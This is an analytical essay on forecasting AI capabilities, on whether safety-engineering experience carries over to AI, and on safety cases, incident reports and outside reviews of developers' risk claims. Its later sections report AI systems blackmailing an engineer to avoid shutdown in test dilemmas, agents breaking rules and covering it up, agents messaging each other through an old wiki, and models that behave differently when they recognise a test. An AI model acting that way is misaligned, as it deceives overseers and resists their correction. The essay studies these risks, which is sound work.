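Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, based her forecast on the trend, but within weeks she thought the forecast was too low. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a faster recent trend and predicted 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

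Later measurements favour her first forecast over the correction, but they used new and harder tasks, so they are not a fair test of either. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the long-run trend, so extending that trend would have correctly predicted growth but underestimated its speed.

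The pace of this trend is better established than the horizon at any given moment. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January version and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for such uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between programmers could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

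Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours took much more. Part of the smooth historical curve in time horizons may reflect how METR's tasks happened to vary in difficulty.

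Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He converts the best models' scores on a general index of ability into METR's measure and estimates that their 80% time horizon in September should have been about 27 hours. On the companies' own work, it was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

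Some of this gap comes from his conversion. In November, METR also directly measured 27 hours, but for success half the time, a much easier standard. For 80% success, METR measured 3.1 hours in May, which is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the companies' figures. But METR's results also suggest that AI does worse when answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

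Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation, and were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. A forecaster who extends the trend can therefore correctly predict performance on the tasks METR measures and still be wrong about a company's work. Similarly, de Havilland's estimate of average stress was a fair guide to bursting but a poor one to fatigue.

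Measurements from inside AI companies can change expert opinion quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project called this level of acceleration "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts earlier. In August, the one who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

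These forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their latest revision depends heavily on an estimate that METR itself considered uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outside experts have to judge how far to trust METR's reading without seeing that evidence.

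### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The institute hoped the 2022 tournament would show whose views on long-range risks deserved the most trust. Participants disagreed greatly about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and a view shared by most of the best short-range forecasters would have gained some credibility. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero.

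With 169 participants, a measured correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so a strong link would probably have shown up if the accuracy scores were reliable. But scores based on 38 questions reflect a good deal of luck. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the differences between participants, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.2. The tournament therefore doesn't rule out a modest link. Even a strong link would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, and those beliefs could be wrong.

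Skill at forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe, which also requires other judgements, such as whether anyone will use AI to cause harm and whether defences will work. Benchmarks give forecasters feedback on capabilities but not on these other judgements. The biology experts were wrong about when a model would pass a test, but that error does not show whether their estimate of the danger was too high or too low.

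Waiting for the outcome will not help much either. If the annual risk of the epidemic they considered were 0.3%, the chance of 20 years without one would be 94%. If the risk were five times as high, at 1.5%, the chance would still be 74%. Twenty years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

Forecasts that come due in 2030 will help show which group is better at less distant questions. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he does not, the superforecasters will have done only slightly better, having given that outcome a 99% chance against the specialists' 91%.

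## Whether safety engineering experience carries over to AI

Nobody will be able to check the accuracy of AI catastrophe forecasts soon enough for the results to be useful, so people who judge the danger often draw on what engineers have learned from making other technologies safe, though they disagree about how much of it applies. The dispute is mostly about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. Alignment research aims to prevent this by making AI systems act as their developers intend.

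### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI to become safe in the way that aircraft did. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that worrying about the safety of human-level AI now is like asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist then, so anyone writing safety rules would have had to guess at their materials, speeds and faults. In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he predicts "a process of iterative refinement" in which developers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix what goes wrong and deploy it more widely, and governments then set standards.

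The Comet's history partly supports him, since engineers learned from the accidents and went on to build very safe jets. But the industry could survive the loss of two aircraft and 56 people, and anyone who compares AI with turbojets assumes that AI accidents would be survivable too.

LeCun's confidence also concerns a kind of AI that developers have not built yet. He considers today's language models hard to control because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Current models often do recover, because otherwise they could not finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

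LeCun prefers systems that plan towards set objectives within built-in limits. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for AI that is "safe by design not by fine-tuning", and dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk from such systems to that of flying. But these systems would be a radical design in Vincenti's sense, with no service record. If companies keep building language models instead, his reasons for confidence do not apply to what they build.

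In a 2016 post quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), LeCun also argued that a takeover by machines would require "many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes and an engine that nobody can turn off. Competent developers will certainly try to build in safeguards, but competent people can still cause a disaster if they apply a sound judgement outside the conditions that made it sound. The Comet inquiry found no negligence, and the engineers who left a value unprotected in Ariane 4's software had judged correctly for Ariane 4.

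### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument less on the machines than on the people who adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call even the most transformative technologies, such as electricity and the internet, "normal". They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because inventing a method is only the first stage. Companies must then turn it into products, and people and organisations must adopt those products and adjust their work to them. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not establish whether a product is useful.

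Slow adoption would give familiar safety methods time to work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when a hospital checked it. They have in mind ordinary precautions like the hospital's check, as well as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and devices that fail safely.

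*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Gradual adoption protects people only if failures appear before the technology becomes widespread. Builders adopted aluminium wiring over several years, for example, but its connections deteriorated so slowly that it was in many homes before the danger became clear. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expresses doubt that institutions can adapt as fast as AI advances, even though companies have good commercial reasons to make their products safe.

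AI companies also use their own models before customers do. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. Caution among customers such as hospitals does not slow this use. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for AI used in medicine, law or transport, and weakest for AI used in AI research, where the developer alone decides how much to delegate and gains the most from delegating quickly.

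### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first serious failure

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers normally learn by trial and error, but can learn from an error only if they survive it. In their view, developers can safely experiment on AI systems only while they are too weak to overpower humanity. Developers will at some point have to apply the results to a system strong enough to do so, and if they have made a serious mistake, they will have no second attempt.

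Yudkowsky and Soares think that making a superhuman AI safe combines the difficulties of three other kinds of engineering. Engineers can't retrieve a space probe for repairs, a nuclear reaction can run faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand intelligent attackers who search for cases the designer forgot.

This is an extreme form of the problem of relevance. A test is safe only if the system cannot take control, so safe tests never cover the cases that matter most, in which it can, and running more of them does not change that. The argument applies even to careful developers, so LeCun's point about stupid mistakes does not answer it.

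The argument that safety engineering experience won't carry over to AI depends on earlier systems giving too little warning. A system with dangerous aims that was slightly too weak might try something and fail, which would give developers evidence of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to behave well until it can win. But that would remove all warning only if every earlier system with the same flaw also hid it successfully, including those that were not yet good at hiding anything. However, if developers fixed only the flaws they could see, they might be left with the ones that models hide well.

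An engineering project can succeed even when there is only one attempt. James Eads's steel arches at St Louis succeeded with an unfamiliar material, partly because he made them much stronger than they needed to be. Bridge engineers can do this because they can calculate loads and strengths. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI system is to behaving badly, so developers cannot simply build in twice the margin they need.

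Confidence in current models does not settle whether safety engineering experience carries over to AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

### Everyday failures and catastrophic ones

The earlier cases suggest that engineers' experience carries over when designs change slowly, failures are frequent and survivable, engineers understand what causes those failures, and tests resemble real use. Current AI meets some of these conditions for everyday failures, such as faulty code or false answers, but hardly any for a catastrophic loss of control.

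| Condition | Everyday failures | Catastrophic loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Partly: new models appear every few months, but developers reuse many methods | Poorly: the systems of most concern do not exist yet |
| Frequent, survivable failures | Yes: users often notice within minutes | No: there has been none, and people might not survive the first |
| Known failure mechanisms | Partly: investigators can rerun a model, but often cannot explain it fully | Mostly theoretical, with some evidence from experiments |
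| Representative tests | Often: companies can try a system in real work on a small scale | No: nobody can safely stage the real situation |

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft investigators. They can copy a model, put it back in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time. They also respond to incidents. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. The refinement LeCun describes is evidently happening for failures of this size.

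How much developers learn before a catastrophe depends on what share of failures are catastrophic. If a fraction f of a mechanism's serious failures are catastrophic, and failures are independent, developers will see an average of (1 − f)/f survivable failures before the first catastrophe. That is 99 warnings if f is 1%, but only one if f is 50%, with an even chance of none. Airliners are close to the 1% case for many mechanisms, because crews usually land safely after a part fails. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe that f is close to 100% for a superhuman system that seeks control.

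Warnings are also useful only if they come from the same mechanism as the failure they are meant to predict. A model misremembering a date is little evidence of whether a more capable one would resist being shut down. It is more relevant if an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks a rule to finish a task and then covers up what it did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that AI systems have attempted this and that Anthropic's researchers now spend considerable effort investigating why. Such cases are the closest AI equivalent to the near misses that people in aviation learn from.

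AI developers are furthest from meeting the condition of stable design. Airliner manufacturers keep a proven design for decades, and Downer considers this the main reason to trust their predictions. An AI company may replace its best model before anyone has thoroughly studied that model's failures, and the faster it improves its models, the shorter each one's record will be. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

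### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers face a smaller version of the transfer problem each time they train a model to behave well, because they can train it on only some situations and have to hope that the good behaviour extends to others. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had done this and which kinds of training prevented it.

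They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training was conversations with users, while the dilemmas had the model acting on its own with software tools. The training had been good enough for models that mostly chatted, but Anthropic had also used it for models that acted, which in engineering terms was outside its operating range.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

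| Training material | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the reasons for it helped much more. The advice material worked as well as the best of these with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. Quality also mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

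Kutasov and colleagues then assessed the models more broadly, in situations unlike those used in training. The model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the original test had reduced misbehaviour in that test but not in the broader assessment. Similarly, de Havilland's overload had improved the Comet specimen's test result without strengthening the aircraft in service, but Kutasov and colleagues found the problem by using a second, different test.

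In one experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of AI systems behaving admirably cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training. Mentioning tools in ordinary safety conversations also helped, even when the model had no reason to use them.

These results are good evidence that alignment training can extend to new situations, at least ones that researchers can construct. They come mainly from Anthropic's smaller and older models. The researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work, so they are less able to predict when the methods will stop working. They also say that their checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

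Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, which covers methods that carried over in particular experiments, because Lindsey was describing wider experience at the same company. Together the two accounts suggest that a developer should not assume good behaviour will extend to a new use without testing it there. Such tests are less trustworthy because language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. According to Lindsey, newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so testers who read the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team wants to directly inspect what happens inside the model.

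### Safety cases

Developers who cannot rely on failure statistics may still be able to reason carefully, as safety engineers do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Supporters of safety cases for AI think the form transfers because it does not depend on any one kind of evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024) that an AI developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

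A safety case for the 787's battery should have separately listed Boeing's unstated assumption that a failure would stay within one cell, along with the evidence for it, a single nail-penetration test. Reviewers could then have seen how little evidence supported the assumption.

Anthropic's August report comes close to being a safety case. The third of eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. The first reason is a service record, which helps only as far as the new models resemble the old ones, and the last depends on the tests being representative.

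A further claim is that, if such misalignment existed anyway, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Strigini would call this a backup claim. Its value depends on which probabilities the words stand for. Suppose that a severely misaligned model would certainly attempt something catastrophic, and that "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the remaining risk is 2%. If it means 0.1%, the remaining risk is 0.04%, or fifty times lower. The calculation also holds only if the safeguards work as well against a misaligned model as against any other. If the monitor is a similar model with the same flaw, both could fail together, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did.

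Critics can use a safety case to find weak steps, but they cannot tell from its structure whether the evidence is relevant or the list of dangers is complete. Anthropic has to claim separately that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which is the same judgement an engineer makes when she declares a fault tree finished. Arguments that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous also stop working as models improve, because a test that a model passes easily cannot show that it lacks a dangerous ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security specialists, notes that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests are no longer informative.

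### Risk models built from experts' probabilities

Other researchers have tried to replace verbal descriptions of risk with numbers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals. Its researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts judge how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI model with a certain score on a hacking benchmark. The researchers then combine these estimates in a simulation.

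Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI allows each group 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million. People who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the number of attempts or the chance of success.

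But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four figures could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when one mistaken belief pushes all four in the same direction. A shared belief about how much a benchmark score matters in real attacks could easily have that effect. The biology trial described earlier found no clear benefit to novices from models that had done very well on a written test.

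This method suits cybercrime because attacks are frequent. Analysts could ask the experts to predict next quarter's figures from insurers or security companies, and score their predictions with Cooke's method before trusting their other answers. Nobody can do this for loss of control. Analysts can use a simulation of that risk to check whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with each other, but they must rely entirely on judgement to assess whether those probabilities are accurate.

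### Incident reports

Aviation owes much of its safety to investigators who establish what happened in accidents and publish their findings. AI companies have begun to do something similar, though not always promptly. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and that OpenAI apparently knew this for many months before telling the public. During such a delay, other companies may be running similar agents without knowing what to look for.

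Developers also have to notice the failure. According to the same commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier, a program that screens use of a model for help with known chemical and biological weapons. If nobody detected misuse in those months, there may have been none, or the gap may have kept the classifier from detecting it.

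An incident report can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. To estimate how often it happens, analysts would also need to know how many times agents did comparable work without trouble, and what share of failures the company's monitoring catches. Without those figures, they cannot tell whether a rise in reported incidents comes from worse behaviour, wider use or better detection. Even with a complete record, they still would not know which everyday incidents are signs of a larger problem.

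### Outside reviewers

Some developers now let outsiders examine their judgements about risk. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, on very different terms. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part, but removed nothing. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning, but not any evidence the company overlooked or left out.

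Reviewers have challenged some of the safety arguments they were given. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR regarded a survey of Anthropic's staff as weak evidence, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers from such a survey. There is good reason for that caution, since the programmers who believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time had actually worked more slowly with it.

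METR had much better access for its review of the August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at AI doubling the speed at which the company's models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate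 was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. The estimate was so close to the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides, that the chance of having crossed it was not far below a half. Readers of the public version could not have known that it was so close. METR could compare the public and non-public versions to check whether Anthropic had reported its own uncertainty fairly, which no outsider could have done from the public text.

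Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Acting on an expectation is sensible for a warning threshold because it leaves time to prepare. But the decision then depends on a forecast, which outsiders can check only if Anthropic later publishes how fast its models improved.

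Reviewers also have to make judgements. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. Good access let METR correct its expectation, but if its staff were wrong about the pace, they could also be wrong about the danger.

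Cotra, writing for herself rather than METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. The claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step in that direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR made its own assessment of the risk from agents inside the companies.

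Publishing the evidence that Anthropic withheld could help other developers move faster, which might increase the danger. A regulator or a second team of reviewers could see the evidence privately, as aviation authorities see manufacturers' design data, and check METR's reasoning without informing competitors. The company still largely decides whether anyone orders such a check. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

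Reviewers could also record what they expect to find before a company opens its files. After a dozen reviews, METR would know how well calibrated its staff are about things like test scores and the pace of research. It would learn far less about their verdict that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. If the risk was 0.1%, the chance of no catastrophe was 99.9%, and if the risk was ten times higher, that chance was still 99%.
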